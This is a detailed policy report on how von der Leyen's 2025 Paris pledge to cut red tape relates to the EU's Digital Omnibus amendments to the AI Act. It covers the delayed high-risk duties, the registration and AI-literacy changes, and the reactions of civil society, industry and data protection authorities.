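# Von der Leyen's Paris pledge to simplify EU AI rules and the Digital Omnibus

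## The Paris speech of February 2025 and the AI Act it referred to

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages over three years. On 11 February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised the AI Action Summit in Paris that the EU would cut red tape. In November 2025 the Commission, which is the EU's executive and proposes its laws, put forward the Digital Omnibus on AI to amend the Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, changed that proposal and adopted it in 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

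Von der Leyen (2025) made the promise late in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (SPEECH/25/471). AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe", she said. She said this was the purpose of the AI Act, which gave 450 million people "one single set of safety rules" in place of 27 different national ones, and that safety was "in the interest of business". At the same time, she said, "we have to make it easier, we have to cut red tape", then added, "And we will." Computer Weekly quoted the spoken version, which differs from the written one by a couple of connecting words.

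She named no article of the Act, no duty to be removed and no date to be changed. The word "it" could mean complying with the Act, which she had just described, or doing business in Europe more generally, and whether she kept her word has to be judged quite differently under each reading.

The Commission's recording of the *keynote speech by Ursula von der LEYEN, President of the European Commission* (2025) lasts just under twelve minutes, and most of it is about investment and computing. Von der Leyen argued that Europe was not late to the AI race, because the race had barely begun, and that Europe's opportunity was in applying AI in industry. She pointed to twelve "AI factories", which give start-ups and scientists access to public supercomputers and are backed by €10 billion. She also promised "gigafactories", much larger computing centres for training very large models, modelled on the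 CERN physics laboratory in Geneva.

The headline figure in von der Leyen's speech was €200 billion of investment, under an initiative called InvestAI. Providers, investors and industry had already pledged €150 billion of this through a separate scheme, the European AI Champions Initiative, and the EU added €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). DW, the German broadcaster, noted that she used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. Her other summit speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, was to European leaders and the heads of AI companies. It made much the same points about investment and did not mention simpler rules.

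### The AI Act as it stood that day

The Act sorts AI systems mostly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons). High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Some other systems carry transparency duties. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and under Article 50(2) providers must mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it as artificial (the marking duty). Most remaining systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no obligations.

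The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

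There are two routes into the high-risk class, and they matter for everything that followed, because they had different start dates.

- **An Annex III system** is high-risk because of its use. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Software that ranks job applicants or scores a person's credit falls here. A provider can take a listed system out of the class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.
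- **An Annex I system** is high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already covers and that needs an outside conformity check. Medical devices and lifts are typical cases. A manufacturer of such a product therefore answers to two sets of rules at once.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Before sale, it must set up risk management and quality management, check its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system complies with the law. After sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess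 the system's effect on fundamental rights. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a tool that screens CVs. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Standards are voluntary, but a company without them has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator. Without them, providers of some biometric systems also cannot assess their own compliance and must use an outside body. The standards for high-risk systems were not ready in February 2025.

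The 2024 text set four main start dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to give staff adequate AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; supervisory structures; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including duties for Annex III systems and the transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for Annex I systems |

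Article 111(2) exempted high-risk systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 from the new duties until their design changed significantly, although systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 in any case.

When von der Leyen spoke, the bans had applied for nine days and the high-risk duties were almost eighteen months away at the earliest. The red tape she promised to cut, where it came from the AI Act, was mostly paperwork that no company had yet had to file.

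### Macron, Virkkunen and Vance

Two other European politicians had made similar promises the day before, in plainer terms. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and the summit's host, told the audience, "We will simplify". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) also quotes him as saying "it's very clear we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, complained of "too much overlapping regulation". She promised that the EU would simplify its rules and apply them in a business-friendly way, according to The Hindu's *Seeking AI boom, France and EU promise to cut red tape*.

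DFRLab concluded from the summit that competition had replaced safety as the main concern of EU leaders. That conclusion fits Macron's remarks better than von der Leyen's. She gave safety as the reason for the Act and did not suggest that Europe should match anyone else's rules.

JD Vance, the US vice president, attacked EU technology law in a speech on 11 February. Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* reports that he singled out the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). More broadly, he urged Europe to ease its rules and join the United States in pursuing the "AI opportunity".

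### What the Commission adopted on the same day

While von der Leyen was in Paris, the Commission adopted two documents in Strasbourg that put figures on the general promise. The first, the European Commission's *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025), kept the existing targets of cutting burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, but extended them from reporting costs to all recurring administrative costs. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put those costs at roughly €150 billion a year in 2022, so a 25% cut meant €37.5 billion by the end of the Commission's term in 2029. The Commission's proposals since March 2023 had total estimated savings of about €5 billion.

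This plan barely mentions the AI Act. The Commission promised to assess within a year whether its digital laws suited smaller businesses, and the Act appears only in an endnote listing seven such laws. The second document, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), set out the year's "omnibus" proposals, each amending several laws at once. In the annexes, the Commission scheduled a "digital package" and a review of all digital legislation for the last quarter of 2025. By the day of the speech, the Commission had therefore set aside time for what became the Digital Omnibus, but had not committed to reopening the AI Act.

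Industry welcomed the plan with reservations. Orgalim (2025), which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, warned that simplification proposals might not deliver substantial simplification after going through the legislative process. It also counted 51 new initiatives in the programme, compared with an average of 43 a year from 2020 to 2023, and called this "back to business as usual".

All of this predates the Paris speech. The 25% target dates from March 2023. Later that year, in *Speech by President von der Leyen*, a video message to a conference in Italy on regulation and AI, von der Leyen said in almost the same words she would use in Paris that Europe had to "make it easier to do business" and embrace AI, and added, "First, this means cutting red tape." The AI Act was then still a bill. The message also gives some support to the broader reading of "it" in the Paris pledge.

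The idea gained weight in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered the report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had asked him to write. Draghi counted around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he warned that overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act could hold back European AI companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists his report as one of three that the 2025 work programme builds on. In the simplification plan, the Commission also cited his argument that accumulating rules limit Europe's growth. The agenda was nearly two years old when Vance spoke, so his speech cannot explain it.

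### The AI Liability Directive

It might still explain one item in the work programme. The Commission announced there that it intended to withdraw its September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people sue over harm from AI systems. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), explains how it would have worked. A claimant who showed that a claim was plausible could ask a court to order disclosure of technical documents. If the claimant then proved the other elements of the case, the court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the harm, though the defendant could try to rebut this. National law would still have determined when a company was liable.

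The timing of the directive's withdrawal looks suspicious. In a leaked draft of the programme's annexes, the European Commission (2025) still listed the directive among pending proposals. According to Orgalim, which had lobbied for the withdrawal, the directive was added to the withdrawal list only on the Tuesday evening; Vance had spoken that same day. Only days earlier, Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament leading work on the directive, had published a timetable running into 2026. Sifted, which covers European start-ups, called the withdrawal a "surprise twist" and mentioned it alongside calls at the summit, including Vance's, to cut red tape.

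The Commission's stated reason for the withdrawal was "no foreseeable agreement", and much evidence supports it. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* recounts that EU governments had shown little interest in the directive since 2022, partly because the EU was also revising its product liability rules to cover software. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who announced the decision, told reporters that such proposals were "stuck sometimes for many years", China Daily reported. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have had some influence, but she thinks the directive's prospects were already poor. The directive was also not the only late addition to the list of withdrawals. An earlier draft had 28, according to Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules*, and the final list had 37. The leaked annexes included a note that more files would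 follow.

Virkkunen then gave a different reason from the one in the work programme. In an interview with the Financial Times that Friday, she denied any American pressure and said the Commission wanted to boost competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. Her explanation is the weaker of the two, because the directive dealt with evidence in court and would have added little routine paperwork. Frattone also expects its loss to hurt victims more than businesses. Voss argued that leaving liability to individual countries would make life harder for European start-ups, which is close to von der Leyen's case for one set of AI rules in place of 27.

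On this evidence, the directive probably failed because governments were deadlocked. Vance's speech could at most have affected when the Commission gave up, and no official account or document made public so far shows that it did.

Parliament and the Council had six months to object, and some of their members did. Euronews (2025) reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal at the end of July. The EU's Official Journal published the formal notice on 6 October, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025). Six weeks later, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act.

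## How the Commission came to propose the Digital Omnibus, and what it contained

The Commission's first attempt at simplification after the Paris speech did not change the AI Act's text. In April 2025 it published the AI Continent Action Plan, a programme for AI investment, and promised to apply the Act in a simple and innovation-friendly way, which in practice meant guidance, templates and a help desk for companies. By November the Commission had decided that the law itself had to change, mainly because the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were late.

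The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for those standards in May 2023, and it revised the request in June 2025 to match the final Act. The two bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many governments also missed their deadline of 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the Act. Some of those authorities approve the outside bodies that must check certain high-risk systems before sale, so the delay could also hold up products. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the November proposal, gives both problems as reasons for changing the law.

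### The campaign to stop the clock

"Stop the clock" became the slogan for postponing obligations before they began to apply. Rumours that the Commission was considering a pause had circulated since May, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. Governments raised the idea formally on 6 June, when telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reports that Dariusz Standerski, secretary of state for digital affairs in Poland, which held the Council presidency, argued for a pause. Czechia proposed a two-year pause, according to *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reported that Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said his country was "very open" to reviewing longer deadlines.

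Virkkunen replied that if standards and specifications were late, "we should not rule out postponing parts of the AI Act". But she warned that merely discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply EU rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*.

On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". They wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Airbus and the French model developer Mistral AI supported the letter. The group behind it was the EU AI Champions, which had pledged €150 billion at the Paris summit. Alphabet and Meta also pressed for a delay, according to Citizen Digital's *EU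 sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered the next day. "There is no stop the clock," he told reporters, and he also ruled out a grace period, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He argued, correctly, that the legislators had fixed the dates and the Commission had to enforce them, but the Commission is also the only body that can propose changing them. He also mentioned a simplification omnibus due later in the year. A reporter then asked about an interview in which Virkkunen had said that a decision on stopping the clock would come in August, and Regnier did not contradict her.

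In September Draghi, whose report had helped set the simplification agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer. The following week, on 22 September, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Drafts of the package leaked in early November. On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

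The Commission never announced a change of mind. Its public position moved from refusing a delay to proposing one sometime in the eight weeks after Volman spoke. But Virkkunen had named the condition for a delay in June, and it was met when the standards bodies missed their August deadline. The proposal contradicts what Regnier said in July but is compatible with Volman's more careful wording, because the bans, the rules for general-purpose models and most transparency duties kept their dates. It is plausible that the Commission held a partial delay in reserve from June and avoided saying so while it still wanted companies to prepare.

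### The consultations

Three public consultations in the spring, on AI, cybersecurity and data, drew 718 responses. A call for evidence on the whole package, open from 16 September to 14 October, drew 513, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms added 106. These figures come from the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The public questionnaire on AI drew only 230 responses, 131 of them from companies or business associations and 14 from NGOs.

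Companies developing AI most often named missing standards and guidance as their main obstacle. Some businesses that wanted a delay asked for about a year without penalties. Others wanted to postpone the rules until standards were available, with suggestions ranging from 6 to 24 months, and some industries, including medical devices and railways, wanted their own timetables. Almost all the NGOs that replied to the call for evidence opposed slowing down, arguing that a delay could discourage companies about to invest in compliance. Many small firms asked for support tools and subsidised checks rather than changes to the law, according to the European Commission's staff document.

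### The link to the Paris speech

The best documentary evidence that the pledge led to the proposal is the first sentence of the proposal's explanatory memorandum. There the European Commission cites *A simpler and faster Europe*, the plan it adopted on the day von der Leyen spoke in Paris, but does not mention the speech. In the staff document, the Commission traces the package to her 2024 political guidelines, the Draghi report and three sets of conclusions by EU heads of government in 2025. In the last set, on 23 October, the leaders asked for simplification packages on digital rules and other subjects. The Commission also cited this request in its slides presenting the package to governments (*Digital Omnibus*, 2025).

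Other evidence weakens the link. SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025* (2025) quotes a passage from the Commission's February work programme that describes the digital package and mentions data protection and cybersecurity, but not AI. In July, Regnier brought up the Paris speech in the same answer in which he refused a delay, but he treated it as a promise about gigafactories and making Europe an "AI continent".

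The speech and the proposal therefore share an origin, but nothing public shows that one caused the other. The Commission had already scheduled a digital package for the end of 2025. It added the delay because standards were missing and governments and companies pressed for more time. Late standards do not explain why the proposal also drops a training duty and a registration form. Those changes are ordinary cuts in paperwork, and they come closest to what von der Leyen promised in Paris.

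### How the delay would have worked

The European Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of help with compliance:

1. The Commission judges whether adequate support exists. This could mean harmonised standards, but also "common specifications", which the Commission adopts itself, or Commission guidelines.
2. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision confirming this.
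3. The duties start 6 months after the decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems.
4. Whatever the Commission decides, the duties start no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The final dates are 16 months later than the original one for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems.

Software for screening CVs, for example, is an Annex III system, so the duties of a company selling it would have begun on 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text. The proposal would make the start date depend on when the Commission acted.

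| Commission's decision | Six months later | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| None | Not applicable | 2 December 2027 |

A decision after 2 June 2027 would make no difference to this company. An earlier decision would give it only six months' notice of its deadline. The Commission included no test for "adequate" support in the text. Parliament and the Council also had to adopt the change before 2 August 2026, or the original date would have applied to Annex III systems.

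### The existing-system exemption

Article 111(2) exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 and remained unchanged. The Commission proposed moving this cut-off to the date when the high-risk duties begin, so a longer delay to those duties would exempt more systems.

Suppose the company first sells its CV-screening tool in October 2027. Under the original Act, the tool would have to comply from its first sale. Under the proposal, if the Commission had adopted no decision, the tool would be exempt because it reached the market before the duties began. The Commission explained in a recital that the exemption covers a "type and model" of system, so selling a single unit before that date would be enough. As long as the tool stayed unchanged, the company could keep selling it to new customers in 2029 and afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements.

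The effect on Annex I systems is larger. The duties for these systems would start up to one year later, but their cut-off would move by up to two years, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028, because the original Act used the same cut-off for both kinds of high-risk system.

The number of products that would benefit depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Software companies update their products often, and a provider that rebuilds its tool could lose the exemption. The Commission said it was preparing guidelines on the related term "substantial modification". The August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities would stay.

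### The other changes

**AI literacy.** The Commission proposed to remove companies' duty to give their staff adequate AI literacy. Governments and the Commission would instead have to "encourage" such training. The Commission argued that one rule for every company did not work and that smaller firms bore too much of the cost. Deployers of high-risk systems would still have to assign trained people to oversee those systems.

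A provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk would no longer have to register it in the EU database, but would still have to write down its reasons before sale and show them to an authority on request.

The Digital Omnibus would give providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 February 2027 to make the systems' output detectable as artificial. New systems would have to comply from August 2026. Businesses had complained about the cost of adding marking to finished systems.

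The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to all AI systems and models, and lowering the threshold for high-risk providers from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". A company using this permission would have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias. It would also have to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from third parties and delete it once the bias was corrected.

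**Small mid-caps** are companies that have outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees and, according to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*, a turnover of at most €150 million. They would get the simpler technical documentation and lower fines that smaller firms already had. The Act normally caps a fine at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher, but for smaller firms the cap is whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would see its maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fall from €15 million to €3 million. All small and medium-sized firms could also use simplified quality management, which until then was only for firms with fewer than ten employees.

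The **AI Office** would become the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The European Commission gave ChatGPT as an example in its slides. The office would also supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model, but not Annex I systems. The Commission would define the office's powers, including fines, in a later act, and would itself carry out the outside checks that some of these systems need before sale. It expected at least 230 systems to fall under the office, plus up to 100 on platforms, and estimated that the new tasks would need 53 staff. This would mainly simplify supervision for large providers, which would answer to one authority instead of as many as 27.

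Smaller provisions dealt with testing and procedure. From 2028, the AI Office could run an EU-level "sandbox" where companies develop and test systems under supervision. Providers of Annex I systems could test them in real conditions before sale. The Commission also gave up its power to impose a standard template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale and promised guidance instead.

The rest of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, merge four laws on data into one, create a single entry point for reporting cyber incidents and repeal most of a 2019 regulation on online platforms. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission presented it alongside plans for digital "business wallets", a data strategy and a wider review of digital law, and put the savings for businesses at up to €5 billion by 2029.

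### The savings estimate and the missing impact assessment

The European Commission estimated that the AI part alone would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, which its staff calculated as yearly amounts.

| Change | Yearly saving | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| End of companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies using AI |
| Later start of high-risk duties | €68–204 million | 34% extra cost without standards, on a base of €200–600 million |
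| Supervision by the AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer public staff across the EU |
| Relief for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies |
| End of registration | €148,500 | €100 for each of 1,485 companies |

More than half of the total comes from AI literacy, even at the top of the range, and that figure rests on an assumed average cost of €1,000 per company. The 34% comes from a survey with 44 responses, and some respondents could not give a figure. The saving from the delay is temporary, because companies would avoid the extra cost of complying without standards only while the duties were suspended. Dropping the registration duty would save almost nothing, so it needs a justification other than cost. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided". Even if the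 AI figures are accurate, they come to about 1% of the €37.5 billion that the Commission had promised to cut from yearly administrative costs by 2029.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares policy options before proposing a law. It wrote that the amendments were "technical in nature", that they supported rules the legislators had already agreed, and that there were no options it could meaningfully compare. The claim about options is hard to accept, because businesses had suggested several forms of delay in the Commission's own call for evidence and NGOs had argued against any delay. In February the Commission had also listed the digital package as "legislative, incl. impact assessment", according to a copy of a work-programme document published by RICS, a professional body for surveyors. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the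 Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected the "technical" description.

The staff document contained some analysis instead of an assessment. In it, the European Commission accepted that the delay could hold back the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but called this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. In the proposal itself, the Commission told Parliament and the Council that it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights.

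## How civil society, industry, MEPs and data protection authorities responded

Drafts of the Digital Omnibus leaked in early November 2025, so the first reactions came before the Commission published its formal proposals. Many of the harshest reactions concerned data protection rather than AI. Press reports often confused objections to the AI proposal with objections to the separate proposal on the GDPR and other laws.

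On 11 November the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, the digital rights network EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote to the Commission about the leaked GDPR changes, according to noyb's *Digital omnibus brings deregulation, not simplification* (2025). Two days later 127 organisations, including trade unions such as Austria's ÖGB, objected to both proposals. They warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history", according to Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, and asked the Commission not to reopen the AI Act.

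On the day of the proposal, noyb (2025) reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew group and the Greens in the European Parliament had called on the Commission to stop. But they were objecting to the GDPR changes, so their call is little indication of how they would vote on AI. Leufer (2025), an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, doubted in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission’s Omnibus* that Parliament would protect either law, pointing out that the centre-right European People's Party had just voted with the far right to weaken environmental rules in an earlier omnibus.

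Euronews, for example, confused the two proposals when it presented a complaint from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, about "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" as criticism of the AI delay. The complaint came from BEUC's *EU’s plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025), which was mostly about companies using personal data without consent and mentioned the AI rules in one sentence.

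The EU's data protection authorities responded to the AI and data proposals in separate opinions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies adopted their opinion on the AI proposal on 20 January 2026, supporting the Commission's general aim but disagreeing with much of the detail. On 11 February they issued *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 2/2026* (2026) on the data proposal, which raised strong objections to some of the GDPR changes, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

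### Delay and the people affected by it

Opponents argued that AI systems would keep influencing job applications, loans and policing without the safeguards the Act had promised. EDRi's *Commission’s Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025) accuses the Commission of "caving to industry's demands". BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues that reopening the Act would undermine the work of businesses that had already prepared for it. The data protection authorities were more measured. EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepts that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but expresses concern about the effect on fundamental rights while the technology is changing so fast.

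Industry argued that companies could not reasonably comply without standards. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the need for a delay "widely acknowledged" in *AI omnibus* (2026). In CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, industry associations cited the Commission's analysis that a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that. They added that other studies put the initial cost at €600,000 once certification and staff were included.

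The associations' figures cover all compliance costs, most of which would remain once standards existed. Commission staff put the extra cost of complying without standards at 34%. The figures therefore support reducing the duties more than they support delaying them.

Leufer replied that the high-risk duties were basic practices that many responsible developers already followed. That is convincing for record-keeping and written documentation, but less so for a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy, for which companies have no agreed benchmark.

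The EDPB and EDPS suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The Commission had postponed the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers together, but the argument about missing standards does not apply equally to all of them. For instance, deployers must tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, and they don't need a technical standard to do that.

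People would still have some protection during the delay, because the Act's bans, the GDPR and discrimination law would all continue to apply to a hiring tool. They would lose the provider's duty to test and document the tool before selling it. For many systems, that loss would outlast the delay because of the exemption for existing systems. The EDPB and EDPS noted that a later cut-off would let more systems qualify, and recalled that they had opposed the exemption as early as 2021. The text supports the critics on this point and is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights.

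### A start date that could move

Groups that disagreed about the delay itself all disliked tying the start date to a Commission decision. EDRi said this delay "without a clear timeline" undermined legal certainty. BDI, the federation of German industry, wanted the delay but asked for "a fixed postponement date rather than a dual mechanism". The EDPB and EDPS also questioned whether a "moveable deadline" would harm legal certainty.

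EDRi's wording goes too far, because the proposal set latest dates for both kinds of high-risk system. The objection about planning still holds, since a company might have had only six months' notice and little basis for predicting the decision.

A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the movable date could have benefited the people these systems affect by letting the duties start early. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that support was adequate, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 1 June 2027, six months before the latest date.

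Industry was also unhappy that the Commission had put the delay in the same proposal as other reforms. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) warned that the August 2026 deadline would make Parliament and the Council choose "urgency over quality" on everything else. It wanted a separate proposal for the delay under an accelerated procedure. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* asked for the same and pointed out that the EU had done this for its sustainability rules. BDI identified which two of the proposal's 33 points the legislators would need to split off.

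Some manufacturers wanted changes to the rules as well as more time. The signatories of the joint statement asked the EU to move products already covered by safety law from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. For Section B, which includes aviation, the Commission has to build those requirements into the sector's own rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) lists machinery, medical technology and industrial software firms among those that need structural reform. The Commission had not proposed moving any sector to Section B.

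### Registration

Leufer thought the worst change to the AI Act, worse than the delay, was that providers would no longer have to record in a public EU database that they had judged an Annex III system not to be high-risk. The Commission had left this change out of its press release.

Leufer explains that this duty began as a compromise. The Commission's original 2021 bill classified every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. During negotiations, legislators added an option for providers to exempt their own systems from that class. Parliament's legal service criticised the idea because it made classification subjective. According to Leufer, the exemption survived only because legislators required providers to register that they were using it.

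EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals asked the legislators in February 2026 to keep the duty. EDRi itself preferred that the legislators reject the whole AI proposal. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reports that the signatories compared the loss of transparency with the Commission's estimated saving of €100 per company, or about two and a half hours of work.

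The EDPB and EDPS also wanted to keep registration and called the savings from dropping it "negligible". They said customers can use the database to check a system before buying it, and regulators can use it to find systems worth investigating. They warned that without registration, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption without thinking it through. BEUC added that nobody would be able to see how often providers used the exemption, or in which countries and sectors.

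The European Commission answered in a recital that making providers register these systems is disproportionate because the systems pose no significant risk, and that providers would still have to document their assessment.

That reply answers the broadest version of the criticism, the 127 organisations' claim that providers could "unilaterally and secretly exempt themselves from all obligations". The 2024 Act already allowed providers to leave the high-risk class, and the proposal still required them to justify doing so. The reply does not address the narrower criticism that an authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows the system exists. Suppose a company sells software that removes duplicate job applications and decides that this is a narrow procedural task. A regulator could find the system and the company's reasons in the database under the 2024 text, but under the proposal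 the assessment would stay in the company's files until a complaint or an inspection drew attention to the software. The Commission also assumes that the provider judged the risk correctly, which registration helps others check.

### The rest of the joint opinion

The EDPB and EDPS agreed in principle that more companies should be able to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They reasoned that uncorrected bias can do more harm than the extra processing, and that no list of high-risk systems will ever be complete. But they wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" test for everyone and, for systems not classed as high-risk, to limit the permission to cases where bias could have serious effects.

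BEUC was more sceptical and preferred to reject the change or restrict it to exceptional cases. It argued that developers can find bias by other methods, and that companies would be tempted to reuse the sensitive data. The proposal forbids using such data where other data would work, but BEUC noted that the company makes that judgement itself.

Both bodies wanted companies to keep their duty to train staff in AI literacy. The data protection authorities proposed guidance on how to fulfil it, which would address the Commission's complaint that the duty was "unspecified" but not its argument about cost. BEUC added that changing "ensure" to "encourage" would matter when consumers sought compensation.

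Both also worried about extending relief to small mid-caps. A company with few employees can sell a system that affects many people, so headcount is a poor measure of risk. The European Commission had, however, kept a sentence requiring every provider, whatever its size, to respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". The proposal would therefore simplify how a mid-sized company shows compliance and reduce its maximum fine, without lowering the standard for its product.

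The data protection authorities welcomed central supervision by the AI Office but feared that national regulators would be powerless if the office chose not to act. They also asked for the main text, not just a recital, to exclude AI systems used by EU institutions, which the EDPS supervises, from the office's remit. BEUC supported a stronger office if it had enough staff: "One bottleneck should not replace another." The Commission expected to move existing employees into 15 of the 53 posts it needed.

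Under the 2024 Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask companies directly for documents. The Commission wanted these bodies to go through market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale. The EDPB and EDPS supported having one contact point but insisted that it pass requests on without undue delay and without judging whether they were necessary. They also asked for data protection authorities to have a formal role in the EU-level sandbox, as they already do in national sandboxes.

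EDPB chair Anu Talus said in the press release on the opinion that innovation and efficiency "can coexist with maintaining accountability of AI providers" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Von der Leyen had said something similar in Paris about safety and business.

### Whether the changes were "technical"

The Commission justified the missing impact assessment by calling its amendments "technical in nature". BEUC replied that the changes went well beyond a "targeted modification" and that the Commission had broken its own lawmaking principles. EDRi argued that there was hardly any evidence yet of how such a new law was working.

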